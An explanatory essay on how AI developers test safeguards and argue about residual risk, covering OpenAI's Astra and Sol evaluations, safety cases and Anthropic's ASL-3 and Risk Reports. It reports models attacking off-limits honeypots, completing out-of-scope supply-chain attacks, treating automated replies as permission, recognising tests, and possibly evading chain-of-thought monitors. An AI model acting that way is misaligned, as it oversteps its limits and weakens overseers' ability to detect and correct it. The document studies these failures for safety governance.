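OpenAI reported a test of dots, always-on agents that run on Astra. Testers sent each agent 500 simulated emails, 166 of which contained attacks meant to make it leak data or divert payments. No attack succeeded in 100 runs, but the true share of runs with a successful attack could still be as high as 3%.

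In another test of dots, an attacker model kept refining its emails and failed in all 2,638 attempts. The rule of thumb's upper limit of about 0.1% is too low here because the attempts came from 100 chains in which each email built on the previous one, so they provide less evidence than 2,638 independent trials.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the attacks a safeguard will face. More trials reduce uncertainty about the kinds of attack already in the test, but not about kinds that nobody has thought to include.

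### Whether the next layer catches what the first one misses

OpenAI relies on several layers of safeguards, so an attack that gets past one may still fail at the next. On its cyber test set, 8.5% of the jailbreaks got past Astra's refusals. Suppose that a classifier behind the model misses 10% of attacks. (The 10% is invented.) If the two layers fail independently, the share of attacks that gets through both is:

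0.085 × 0.10 = 0.0085, or 0.85%

But an attack that fools the model may also be good at fooling the classifier, for instance because both learned from similar examples. If half of the attacks that beat the refusals also beat the classifier, the share is:

0.085 × 0.50 = 0.0425, or 4.25%

Five times as many attacks now get through. The classifier could still miss only 10% of all attacks if it did a little better on the ones Astra would have refused anyway. A developer that tested each layer separately would get the same two numbers in both cases, so it wouldn't detect the increase.

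The difference grows when attackers can keep trying. With 100 independent attempts, an attacker would have about a 57% chance of at least one success at the lower rate and about 99% at the higher one. OpenAI can ban accounts to stop anyone from making that many attempts, which is one reason account checks matter even when the other layers work well.

Developers can make the layers less likely to share weaknesses. In biology, OpenAI does this by training the model's refusals separately from its classifiers. Testers should check whether this has worked by running the second layer on the attacks that beat the first, or by attacking the whole system at once. OpenAI attacked the whole system in its red-teaming of Astra. The 91.5% refusal rate comes from a test of the model alone, so it can't show how many of the remaining attacks the classifiers would have caught.

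### Honeypots and simulated attacks

All of these measures concern people who try to misuse a model. To test for misalignment, developers have to find out what the model does when nobody asks it to cause harm. One way is to plant a *honeypot*, a decoy that the model has no permission to attack.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a honeypot test from the hardest problems in ExploitGym. In each problem, the model must break into a target and recover a piece of hidden text. OpenAI hid a second copy of the text in nearby infrastructure that was off limits but easier to attack. A well-aligned model should leave that copy alone, even if it repeatedly fails at the assigned problem.

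Sol seriously attacked the honeypot in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning effort. OpenAI's earlier announcement gave the figure as 56%. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs. On 22 September OpenAI reported a rerun with slightly updated tests, in which Sol made attempts in 59.6% of runs and Astra again made none. OpenAI says it didn't train Astra on similar honeypots, although it penalises cheating and unauthorised actions across its training.

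Astra's result of zero attacks should be read as cautiously as any other clean result. Sol solved 0.3% of the assigned problems in the rerun, which implies at least about 300 runs. If Astra had about 300 runs too, its true attack rate in this test could still be as high as about 1%. OpenAI also notes that the test contains only two kinds of decoy.

A different AISI test, published on 28 September, had a less reassuring result. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes simulations in which Astra completed supply-chain attacks, meaning it inserted malicious code into software that other people use and that was outside the scope of its assignment. Astra did this in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had turned off the cyber classifiers, and the models could not access any real system.

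| Test | What testers counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's honeypot | Runs with a serious attack on an off-limits decoy | 55.4% | 0% |
| OpenAI's warnings test | Runs in which the model looked for a way around a barrier at work | 64% | 19% |
| AISI's simulation | Runs with a completed attack on out-of-scope software | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Sol looks worse than Astra in OpenAI's tests but better in AISI's. Several differences might explain this, but the classifiers can't, because neither OpenAI's honeypot test nor AISI's simulation used them to block the model.

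The clearest factor in whether a model misbehaved was how clearly its instructions set its limits. In the version of AISI's test described in OpenAI's system card, Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Vague instructions may also have contributed to an incident outside a simulation, when Sol acted outside AISI's practice network during an exercise. Nobody had told the agents how they could use the internet, and AISI named this as a possible contributing cause, according to OpenAI.

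In AISI's simulation, Astra often asked the user for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Asking is better than not asking, but it provides little protection if the model takes such a vague answer as approval.

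The two tests also counted different things. OpenAI counted serious attempts, while AISI's 29.2% covers completed attacks, which require skill as well as willingness. Sol might have had a lower rate partly because it was less able to finish an attack. Ability can't be the whole explanation, because AISI also found that Astra carried out a range of other unauthorised actions more often than the older models.

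Finally, Astra may have recognised that the tests weren't real, which AISI considers the main limitation of its results. It might leave a decoy alone because it suspects a trap, or attack a target because it believes nobody will get hurt. But a model that attacks only what it believes to be fake is still dangerous if it is sometimes mistaken. In earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly concluded that parts of a real environment were simulated and then acted outside their limits.

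Astra had no failures in the honeypot test, which is good evidence that OpenAI fixed something close to the behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach. The result is only weak evidence that Astra respects limits in general, and its results on the other two tests in the table count against that. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI revised it to say that finding no failures in these tests doesn't establish reliability elsewhere.

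### Astra's less revealing reasoning

Astra's chain of thought gives monitors less evidence than Sol's did, partly because it is shorter. OpenAI concluded that models like Astra could evade chain-of-thought monitors if they tried, based mostly on tests in which staff told the model to evade them.

This weakens any claim that monitoring will catch a misaligned model in time, because a developer can no longer assume that a detection rate measured on Sol also applies to Astra. How much this matters depends on the harm. If an agent deletes a database, a monitor can detect the deletion whatever the model writes, and OpenAI's monitors did much better when they had access to actions as well as reasoning. But if a model deliberately underperforms on a safety test, its chain of thought may be the only evidence of intent.

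The same problem affects some of the evidence that Astra is well aligned. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with both models and had a monitor look for misaligned behaviour. The monitor flagged 34 serious cases for Astra and 73 for Sol. But OpenAI identified these cases partly by reading the models' reasoning, so Astra could have received fewer flags because its reasoning reveals less. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since serious cases usually involve visible actions such as disabling a monitoring system or uploading private data. Still, OpenAI can't treat its evidence about alignment and its evidence about monitoring as fully independent when it argues that alignment makes up for weaker monitoring.

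Outside reviewers have also questioned how much these rates prove. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* rejects broad claims about a model's alignment that rest on counts from everyday tasks. Apollo Research found that Astra often showed awareness of being tested, in up to half of samples at the highest reasoning effort. Because of this and the short time it had for testing, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence either way.

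AISI found that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not directly test whether the model can do so. OpenAI says it will not accept monitoring getting worse beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It did not state the limit in the system card.

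## Writing the safeguards report and estimating residual risk

The SAG can't tell from a 91.5% refusal rate or a clean honeypot test how likely a severe attack is once customers have the model. OpenAI's staff have to turn such results into an argument about risk, which they do in the safeguards report. The report has four parts, and OpenAI has published some information on each of them for Astra:

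- The ways severe harm could happen in the planned release, each matched with safeguards and security controls. OpenAI has published three catastrophic scenarios and a general account of its safeguards.
- Details of how well the safeguards work. The system card gives refusal rates, honeypot results and the outcome of attacks by outside firms.
- An assessment of the residual risk. OpenAI has discussed this publicly mostly in words.
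- Any notable limitations of the information. OpenAI has published some of these, such as the narrow range of its honeypot test.

The full report is internal. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its capability results and its reasoning for the decision. If the model is beyond High, OpenAI also promises to publish information about the safeguards, though it may summarize or redact this. It doesn't promise to publish the list that matches routes with safeguards, or the assessment of residual risk. A reader can therefore learn how often jailbreaks got past Astra's refusals in a test, but OpenAI doesn't have to disclose the chance of a severe attack that it inferred from the result.

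Each report also applies only to a particular kind of deployment. If OpenAI let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data), the customers might remove refusals that the existing report relied on, and staff would have to reassess the risk.

### The safety case as a form of argument

OpenAI's framework lists what the report should contain but not how the parts should fit together. Developers can structure the report as a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the British Ministry of Defence's definition, under which the case must be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". A safety case holds only for the setting it specifies, since a model that is safe enough for 50 vetted security firms might be far too dangerous for the general public.

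The author of a safety case starts with a top claim, divides it into sub-claims that would together make it true, and attaches evidence to each. The author should also state what would break each sub-claim. Suppose a developer's top claim is that selling a cyber model will add no more than a stated amount to the yearly chance of a severe attack. Its safety case might look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would break it |
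|---|---|---|
| The listed routes account for nearly all the risk | Threat modelling with experienced attackers and defenders | An incident that follows an unlisted route |
| Ordinary customers will very rarely get a working attack from the model | Red-teaming of the whole system | A universal jailbreak that spreads online |
| Vetted customers won't misuse the model, and nobody else can use their accounts | Identity checks, security keys and reviews of use | A corrupt employee or a hijacked account |
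| Staff will fix a failure before attackers can exploit it | Response times in drills and past incidents | An attack that takes only hours |

The top claim needs all four sub-claims, so excellent red-teaming can't make up for a missing route. The format also makes gaps easier to find, because a critic can ask what evidence supports "nearly all". That question might never come up in a report organised by test.

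OpenAI already does part of this to meet its legal obligations. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold.

The simplest kind of safety case is an *inability* case, in which the developer argues that the model can't do the dangerous thing. OpenAI relied on this argument until 2025. It no longer works once a model is rated Critical, so the developer needs a case based on safeguards, which is harder to make because the developer has to predict what attackers will do.

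### From red-team hours to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a safety case for a hypothetical developer that sells access to an AI assistant. Without safeguards, the assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The paper defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000.

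Their top claim is that the assistant doesn't add more than a threshold amount of expected harm, which the developer might measure in deaths or dollars per year. To support it, the developer argues that only one route to harm matters, that its safeguards and procedures keep the risk on that route below the threshold, and that the safeguards will stay in place. Most of the work goes into estimating the risk on that route:

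1. Threat-model experts write a set of harmful requests like those an attacker on this route would make.
2. Red-teamers try to get the requests answered, in any order they like. Graders score each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's). Each red-teamer's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent.
3. The developer accounts for bans separately. It lets red-teamers keep their accounts, tells them when the system would have banned them, and adds time to their totals. Another team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks.
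4. The developer combines the curves and extrapolates them, to estimate how much time an attacker would need to get any given number of answers.
5. It enters the estimate into an *uplift model*, which calculates the extra harm to expect each year.

The uplift model treats safeguards mainly as a delay. Suppose an attacker needs answers to 40 requests and can use two a day, so that the project takes 20 days with an unguarded model. If getting past the safeguards takes another 60 days, the attacker reaches the same point after 80. If half of all attackers would persist for 20 days but only a tenth would persist for 80, the safeguards have cut the number who get that far by four-fifths. (These figures are invented.)

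In the paper's mathematics, the added risk is:

added harm per year = *a* × *D* × (*P*ₛ − *P*₀)

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the expected damage from a successful one. *P*ₛ is an attempt's average chance of success when attackers have the safeguarded model, and *P*₀ is its chance when they have no model. Both are averages over attackers with different amounts of patience:

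*P* = ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The function *p*(*t*) gives the chance of success after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. The red-team results come in through one further equation:

*p*ₛ(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*ᵤ(*r*/*Q*)

An attacker who makes *Q* requests a day to the unguarded model takes *r*/*Q* days to make *r* requests, and then has a chance *p*ᵤ of success. With the safeguards on, the attacker needs extra time *E*(*r*), which the red team has estimated, to reach the same chance.

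Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model and say that some are false, but that a developer can make all of them err on the side of caution. At least three would cause problems in cybersecurity. One is that the number of attempts per year is fixed, although a powerful hacking AI might attract people who would never have tried without it. Another is that attempts are independent, although one shared jailbreak could help every attacker at once. The third is that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes, although a hacking AI could also increase the damage by letting an attacker hit hundreds of targets instead of one.

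The paper also covers safeguards that fail after release. The developer in its example keeps paying the red team to look for jailbreaks, including on black markets, and must correct any problem within a month. To check whether a month is fast enough, the paper simulates many deployments in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats every safeguard. With its example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, because novices need a long time to complete an attempt.

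This part of the argument is hardest to apply to cyber, because Astra needed only 29 hours to break into a browser. The paper acknowledges that its case is difficult to make when a few requests can cause great harm, and it leaves fast attacks to future work. A developer of cyber models would have to respond within hours, or show that ordinary users almost never get the first exploit.

Much of the safety case's underlying evidence is "expert assessment", including the evidence that the requests are representative and that the uplift model's inputs are cautious. The authors call the uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, though they think an uncertain model is generally better than none.

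Some of the evidence is also outdated. The authors dismiss some misalignment risks because the assistant can't cause large-scale harm on its own, and because language models don't seem able to fake good behaviour well enough to survive safety testing. A developer couldn't use the first argument for a model rated Critical in cyber, and OpenAI's sandbagging tests on Astra make the second doubtful. The format does let a reader see which claims depend on the outdated evidence.

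### A worked estimate

A much simpler calculation shows what drives an estimate of residual risk. All the figures are invented. Suppose that 20 capable groups try to cause a severe cyberattack each year. Without the model, each has a 0.1% chance of success, and with an unguarded version each has a 0.6% chance. Then:

existing risk = 20 × 0.001 = 0.02 attacks per year

risk added by the unguarded model = 20 × (0.006 − 0.001) = 0.1 attacks per year

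Now suppose the developer adds safeguards, and only the groups that get past them benefit from the model:

if 5% get past: 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 attacks per year, or one in 200 years

if 20% get past: 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.02 attacks per year, or one in 50 years

The release raises the existing risk by a quarter at 5% and doubles it at 20%. The developer still has to decide whether either increase is acceptable.

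The 5% has to be a group's chance of getting past the safeguards over its whole campaign, including every retry. If each try had an independent 5% chance of success, a group that could make 20 tries would have a 64% chance of getting past at least once, and the added risk would be about one attack in 16 years. For the same reason, the developer couldn't simply use the 8.5% success rate of jailbreaks against Astra's refusals in OpenAI's test.

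The calculation multiplies its inputs, so doubling any one of them doubles the result. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the input with the widest plausible range. The table varies one input at a time, starting from the 5% case.

| Input | Starting value | Plausible range | Added attacks per year | Whether anyone can measure it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that try each year | 20 | 5 to 50 | 0.00125 to 0.0125 | Poorly, because unsuccessful groups may stay hidden |
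| Increase in each group's chance of success | 0.5 percentage points | 0.05 to 2 points | 0.0005 to 0.02 | No, because there are no past attacks of this size to learn from |
| Share of groups that get past the safeguards | 5% | 2% to 20% | 0.002 to 0.02 | Partly, by simulating whole campaigns |

The increase in each group's chance of success has the widest range, so it contributes most to the uncertainty. Testers can check whether a model writes a working exploit, but they can't run an experiment to find out whether a group could use that exploit to cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The model adds one severe attack every 20,000 years if all three inputs are at the favourable end of their ranges, and one every five years if all three are at the unfavourable end.

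A few years without a severe attack after a release would be weak evidence that the safeguards worked. Even if every group had the model without safeguards, there would be about a 55% chance of no severe attack in five years.

The estimate is more useful for comparing safeguards than for predicting attacks. Cutting the share of attempts that get past the safeguards from 20% to 5% removes three-quarters of the added risk, whatever the other two inputs are. The developer also has the most control over this input. So a developer can have good reason to think that one set of safeguards leaves a quarter as much added risk as another, even if it has almost no idea how many attacks either will prevent.

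Different patterns of failure can also produce the same 5% average. One group in 20 might get past the safeguards every year, or nobody might get past them until a public jailbreak lets all 20 through for one year in 20, leaving no protection that year. A developer that expects the second pattern should put more effort into finding and fixing jailbreaks quickly.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 report

Anthropic has published a redacted version of a complete safeguards report on AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic first applied these protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it hadn't determined that the model needed them but couldn't rule this out.

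In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic declined to estimate the residual risk as a probability of catastrophe because it lacked solid real-world statistics for such an estimate. Its policy required safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic interpreted this to mean that it must identify the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in them.

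Its central assumption was that an attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Such an attacker would probably need a universal jailbreak that left the model's answers accurate and detailed. Anthropic considered a publicly known jailbreak of this kind the most likely threat, and went through six others that it thought unlikely:

- An attacker finds a universal jailbreak alone and keeps it secret.
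- An attacker buys one, for example on a black market.
- An attacker gets an exemption meant for trusted users, or steals access from someone who has one.
- An attacker steals the model's weights.
- A thief makes a stolen copy widely available, and an attacker uses it.
- An attacker pieces together the necessary help from harmless-looking questions.

The main evidence was a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight. Those four spent an estimated 50 hours on average, and at least 33 each. The answers they got were usually less complete than those of a model without safeguards, although Anthropic points out that people moved on as soon as an answer was good enough to pass.

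These results apply only loosely to Claude Opus 4 because the challenge used earlier classifiers. The ones Anthropic released were smaller, had a stricter limit on false alarms and initially covered only biological weapons. Anthropic acknowledged in the report that they might be less robust. To partly address this, it tested a release candidate on stored jailbreaks from an earlier bounty programme. The candidate scored 98.3%, compared with 93.1% for an older system that had withstood thousands of hours of attacks. This is good evidence that the classifiers resist known attacks, but weaker evidence that they would resist new ones.

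Anthropic's one numerical forecast was that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. This is probably the most valuable sentence in the report, because outsiders can look for such jailbreaks and count the days. They have no similar way to check the claim that buying a jailbreak is "unlikely".

Whether that forecast is reassuring depends on the threat. One day of access does little for someone who needs help for weeks, but a cyberattacker could wait for such a day, obtain an exploit and keep it. A developer that applied Anthropic's argument to a cyber model would have to replace the central assumption that an attacker needs prolonged help, and the conclusion would probably no longer hold.

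Anthropic also described what would weaken its argument, such as evidence that attackers need less time with the model than it had assumed, or that jailbreaks sell for more than it pays. Its bounty programme offered up to $26,000, or $520 an hour for a jailbreak that takes 50 hours to find. The company promised to investigate any significant change it learned of and take corrective action within 30 days.

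Anthropic expected to fix many individual jailbreaks much faster. In one test, it trained a classifier on machine-written variations of earlier attacks, and the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building and evaluating a new classifier took less than three hours, though releasing it could take days. The training also raised the rate of false alarms on a set of difficult biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

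### Risk Reports

Under version 3 of its policy, Anthropic publishes company-wide Risk Reports. It described the first, from February 2026, as an evaluation of how much catastrophic risk its systems pose, given their capabilities and the measures in place. The current rules require a new report every three to six months, covering all publicly released models and some internal ones. For each threat, Anthropic must assess the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. It must then give an overall assessment and explain whether and why it believes the benefits justify the risks.

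A company-wide report like Anthropic's is better suited than OpenAI's safeguards reports to risks that build up across many models. Anthropic must also report where its practices differed from those described in its previous report and how this affected the risk. A report written once, before a launch, can become inaccurate without anyone noticing.

Weighing benefits has a drawback, because it allows Anthropic to proceed with a risk it considers high if it thinks the benefits are large enough. And because Anthropic has no cyber threshold, the threats that every Risk Report must cover don't include cyber misuse by customers. Anthropic may add it, but could meet the policy's requirements for a Risk Report without estimating the risk that has led OpenAI to rate two models Critical.

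Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls flexibility the policy's fundamental design principle. This flexibility gives whoever writes a Risk Report considerable freedom to decide what counts as a strong argument.

### Who argues the other side

The people who write these documents all work for a company that wants to release the model, may own shares in it, and know which conclusion would please their colleagues. This can distort a report even if nobody lies. They might choose the middle of a range instead of its cautious end, or stop looking for routes to harm once the list seems respectable. GovAI considers Anthropic's Risk Reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still largely rely on self-reporting.

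The ASL-3 report shows how much a developer can decide for itself. Anthropic wrote the standard, chose how to interpret it and judged that it had met it. The company acknowledged that a reader could interpret the standard more strictly, for instance as requiring protection against unlikely paths too. It rejected that interpretation partly because the burden would be disproportionate to the benefits. That may well be right, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing its reasoning, but it had an interest in reaching that conclusion.

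One remedy would be for the developer to appoint a separate team to argue that the model is too dangerous to release. This opposing team would see the same data as the reporting team, which writes the safeguards report, and its case would go to the decision-makers unedited. In the worked estimate, the reporting team might defend 5% as the share of groups that get past the safeguards, while the opposing team might argue for 20%. Decision-makers would then see both figures and the reasons for the difference.

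Clymer and colleagues suggest rules for red-teamers that would also suit such a team. In their example, the developer pays contractors a bonus for getting past the safeguards and makes sure they have no equity in the company. An internal team could rarely be this independent, since many employees own shares, so a developer might have to hire outsiders.

Anthropic has adopted a milder version. Its experts draft the Risk Report, then ask colleagues to look for weak methods and gaps in the analysis. The chief executive receives these comments with the report, and the board gets them after he and the official responsible for the policy have approved the report. The company also says it will put significant effort into investigating the case for risk. But people who comment on a draft tend to accept its structure, and may criticise the answer to one question without noticing that the draft omits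 a more important one.

Anthropic also plans to use outside reviewers, who must have no financial interest in the company and shouldn't depend on it for their success. Its policy requires outside review only in some cases, such as when a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public report omits information important for judging the risk. At OpenAI, the SAG may ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence, but it doesn't have to.

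An opposing team could also do harm, because it can always imagine a cleverer attacker, and managers will stop listening if it objects to every release. Clymer and colleagues similarly warn about evaluations so cautious that they keep "crying wolf".

Both sides could reduce this problem by agreeing before a test what result would change their minds. Suppose red-teamers simulate 20 independent campaigns, and the authors agree to give up their estimate of a 5% success rate if three or more succeed. If the true rate is 5%, three or more will succeed only about 8% of the time. If it is 20%, three or more will succeed about 79% of the time. The test doesn't measure how many groups will attack or how much damage they could do, but the authors would find it much harder to explain away three successes after agreeing to the rule.

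## Deciding how much residual risk is acceptable

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI said it believed Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". It didn't publish an estimate of the remaining risk or a limit on how much was acceptable. The Preparedness Framework doesn't set a limit either.

OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimize" is unclear about how far a risk must be reduced. "Minimize" suggests adding safeguards until more would not help, while "sufficiently" suggests stopping earlier, once the risk is low enough. OpenAI uses the same phrase for High and Critical models, so it is also unclear whether a Critical model needs stronger safeguards or just needs them sooner.

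In its announcement, OpenAI mostly compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had refused more jailbreaks and left the honeypots alone. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI also believed the safeguards on its public models in July would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, and it had since built stronger ones for Astra. These are good reasons to think the safeguards had improved, but Astra can do much more damage than Sol if they fail. If new safeguards let half as many attackers through, and the new model triples the help each of them gets, the added risk goes up by half.

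### What the Safety Advisory Group has to weigh

According to OpenAI's framework, the SAG bases its finding on the model's level of capability, the risks in the threat model, the safeguards and their effectiveness, and the baseline risk from other developers' models. To judge the baseline, it reviews rival models that have crossed the same thresholds and any public evidence of how their developers protect them. OpenAI doesn't explain how to combine these four factors, and it doesn't list the benefits of a release among them.

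Before it recommends a release, the SAG must be "confident" that the safeguards are sufficient, so doubt should count against going ahead. But the framework also tells the SAG to keep any further demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while mitigating the risk. On a fair reading, the SAG may choose the less disruptive of two adequate safeguards, but may not accept an inadequate one to avoid disruption. Without a stated level of adequacy, the SAG could easily accept an inadequate safeguard while believing it to be adequate.

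OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is more explicit about accepting risk. OpenAI considers both the scale and the probability of harm, and doesn't deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless added measures reduce the risk enough. It also applies *safety margins*, or allowances for error. Its only example is a margin on capability, treating a model as having crossed a threshold when testers can't rule that out, as it did with GPT-5.3-Codex. It gives no example of a margin on safeguards, which might mean assuming that 10% of attackers get through when tests suggest 5%.

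Acceptance of the residual risk is provisional, because the governance framework requires a written justification that lists conditions under which the acceptance would lapse, such as a universal jailbreak spreading online. But the public document doesn't state what level of risk is acceptable.

### Four rules for accepting a risk

In the estimate from the discussion of safeguards reports, a hypothetical release added 0.005 severe attacks a year if 5% of capable groups got past the safeguards, and 0.02 if 20% did. If each attack cost $200 billion, the expected damage would be $1 billion a year in the first case and $4 billion in the second. Whether the developer may release the model depends on which rule it follows.

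| Rule | Condition for release | At 0.005 attacks a year | At 0.02 attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | The added risk is no more than a set figure, here 0.01 a year | Release | Don't release |
| As low as reasonably practicable | The developer has added every safeguard whose cost is in proportion to the harm it prevents | Release after adding a $300 million safeguard | Release after adding that safeguard and probably others |
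| Marginal risk | The release adds little to what attackers can do with other models | Depends on rivals | Depends on rivals |
| Benefit-weighted | The expected benefits exceed the expected harm | Release if the benefits exceed $1 billion a year | Release if the benefits exceed $4 billion a year |

*A fixed limit* is the easiest rule to state. In this example, the added risk reaches the limit of 0.01 attacks a year when 10% of groups get past the safeguards. If testers ran 29 independent simulated campaigns and none succeeded, they could be 95% confident that the share was below 10%. But that result covers only one input. If 50 groups try each year instead of 20, a 5% share gives 0.0125 attacks a year, which is over the limit, so the release fails.

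The rule also has to specify which estimate counts. A developer that considers 5% and 20% equally likely has an average estimate of 0.0125 attacks a year, which is over the limit. It would have to be at least two-thirds sure of the 5% figure to bring the average down to 0.01. Even if each release stays under the limit, the total risk can be large. Ten models in use at the same time, each adding 0.009 attacks a year, would add about one severe attack every 11 years.

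*As low as reasonably practicable* is a standard from British safety law. The developer compares the cost of each further safeguard with the harm it would prevent. Suppose one costs $300 million a year and halves the added risk:

starting at 0.005: 0.0025 × $200 billion = $500 million of damage prevented a year

starting at 0.02: 0.01 × $200 billion = $2 billion of damage prevented a year

The developer has to add the safeguard in both cases. Since 1949, British courts have gone further, letting an employer refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Under that test, the developer might also have to add a safeguard costing $600 million.

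This rule requires a less precise estimate of risk than a fixed limit might suggest. The $300 million safeguard is worth its cost whenever the added risk is above 0.003 attacks a year, so the developer doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 0.005 or 0.02. However, the rule would permit a very large risk if no affordable safeguard reduced it. The developer also has a weak incentive to follow the rule, because it pays the $300 million while other people avoid most of the $500 million in damage. OpenAI, for example, says that securing its research environments caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

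*A marginal-risk rule* counts only what the release adds to the models attackers can already use. Suppose a rival sells an equally capable model, and 20% of groups can get past its safeguards. The developer's own safeguards stop all but 5%. If those 5% could also have used the rival's model, the new release adds nothing. If success against one company's safeguards says nothing about success against the other's, then:

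newly helped groups = 0.05 × 0.80 = 4%

added risk = 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.004 attacks a year

If the rival had published its weights without any safeguards, every group would already have an unguarded model, and the rule would let the developer drop all its safeguards. The baseline can also change after the decision. Nobody can recall published weights, but a rival that sells access through its own servers can fix its safeguards a month later.

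OpenAI chooses which capabilities to track by comparing outcomes with a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. But when it judges safeguards, it takes into account what rivals have released since then.

*A benefit-weighted rule* requires an estimate of how much defensive use is worth. The worked estimate assumed 0.02 severe attacks a year without the model. Defenders using the model would have to prevent a quarter of those attacks to offset an added 0.005 a year, and all of them to offset an added 0.02. They would also prevent many smaller attacks, and this could be worth more in total, but it is hard to measure. For example, GPT-6 Cyber helped find hundreds of new flaws in the Linux kernel, but fixing a flaw prevents damage only if somebody would otherwise have exploited it.

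The developer should also count only the benefits that a safer option couldn't provide. If giving vetted defenders trusted access would provide 90% of the defensive value, only the other 10% can justify giving everyone the same hacking ability.

OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" could mean a fixed limit or a duty to do whatever is reasonably practicable, and the baseline on the SAG's list also brings in marginal risk. For cyber, combining a limit with the reasonably practicable standard seems the most defensible. A developer can estimate how much a safeguard reduces risk better than it can estimate the risk itself, and the limit covers cases where no practicable safeguard helps enough. Used alone, a marginal risk rule would permit any amount of risk if rivals were careless enough, and a rule that weighs risks against benefits would do the same if the expected benefits were large enough.

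### OpenAI's marginal-risk clause

OpenAI's framework includes a specific provision for careless rivals. If another developer builds or releases a model at High or Critical without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may change the level of safeguards it requires of itself in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and may then adjust only on three conditions:

- OpenAI assesses that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
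- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The reasoning is that a rival's unprotected model raises the risk to everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. This argument applies to a model that attackers can use, but much less to one that a rival has built and not released. When OpenAI announced the framework, it mentioned only the case where a rival releases such a system.

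Suppose OpenAI's safeguards let 5% of groups through and a rival's let 20% through. OpenAI cites the rival and relaxes its own requirement to 15%, which is still more protective than the rival's safeguards. If the two sets of safeguards fail independently, the total risk the two models add rises from 0.024 to 0.032 attacks a year. OpenAI's ability to go ahead then depends on whether an increase of a third is "meaningful", which the framework doesn't define. If any group that could beat OpenAI's safeguards could also beat the rival's, the total wouldn't rise, but OpenAI would need good evidence about the rival's safeguards to know that.

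The requirement to acknowledge a change publicly is probably the most useful of the three, because outsiders can check whether OpenAI has done it. OpenAI's announcement of its decision on Astra contains no such acknowledgement, so the ordinary standard should have applied to Astra's safeguards.

However, the SAG considers the baseline risk from other companies' models in every decision, and the framework doesn't apply any of the three conditions to that step. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore make the SAG more willing to approve a release without OpenAI ever announcing that it had lowered a requirement. Presumably OpenAI intends the clause to cover any real lowering of the standard, but such a change is hard to detect because the ordinary standard isn't numerical.

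### Anthropic's pause and its competitors

Anthropic used to promise more firmly that it would pause if its protections weren't ready. In February 2026, it rewrote the policy and added an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". If Anthropic lacks a significant lead over a competitor, it no longer promises to pause. The July version also has an appendix of that name.

GovAI reports that Anthropic now thinks some of its old commitments make sense only under certain conditions, mainly to do with how other developers behave. If a developer six months ahead of its rivals pauses for three months to improve its safeguards, the dangerous capability reaches the world three months later and with better protection. If a developer level with its rivals does the same, a rival still releases a model with that capability on the original date. On this view, Anthropic has retained its commitment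 to pause for the cases where a pause would do the most good.

Companies have the strongest reasons to rush when they are equally advanced, but if two such companies both followed Anthropic's rule, neither would have promised to stop, however dangerous their models were. A lead is also hard to measure, since each company knows little about what its rivals have built but not released.

In the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee who takes "significant responsibility" for the change expects the move away from hard commitments to upset some people. The author replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The author also accepts that people could easily have thought Anthropic had committed to pause even if other developers didn't, and that Anthropic was responsible for that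 impression.

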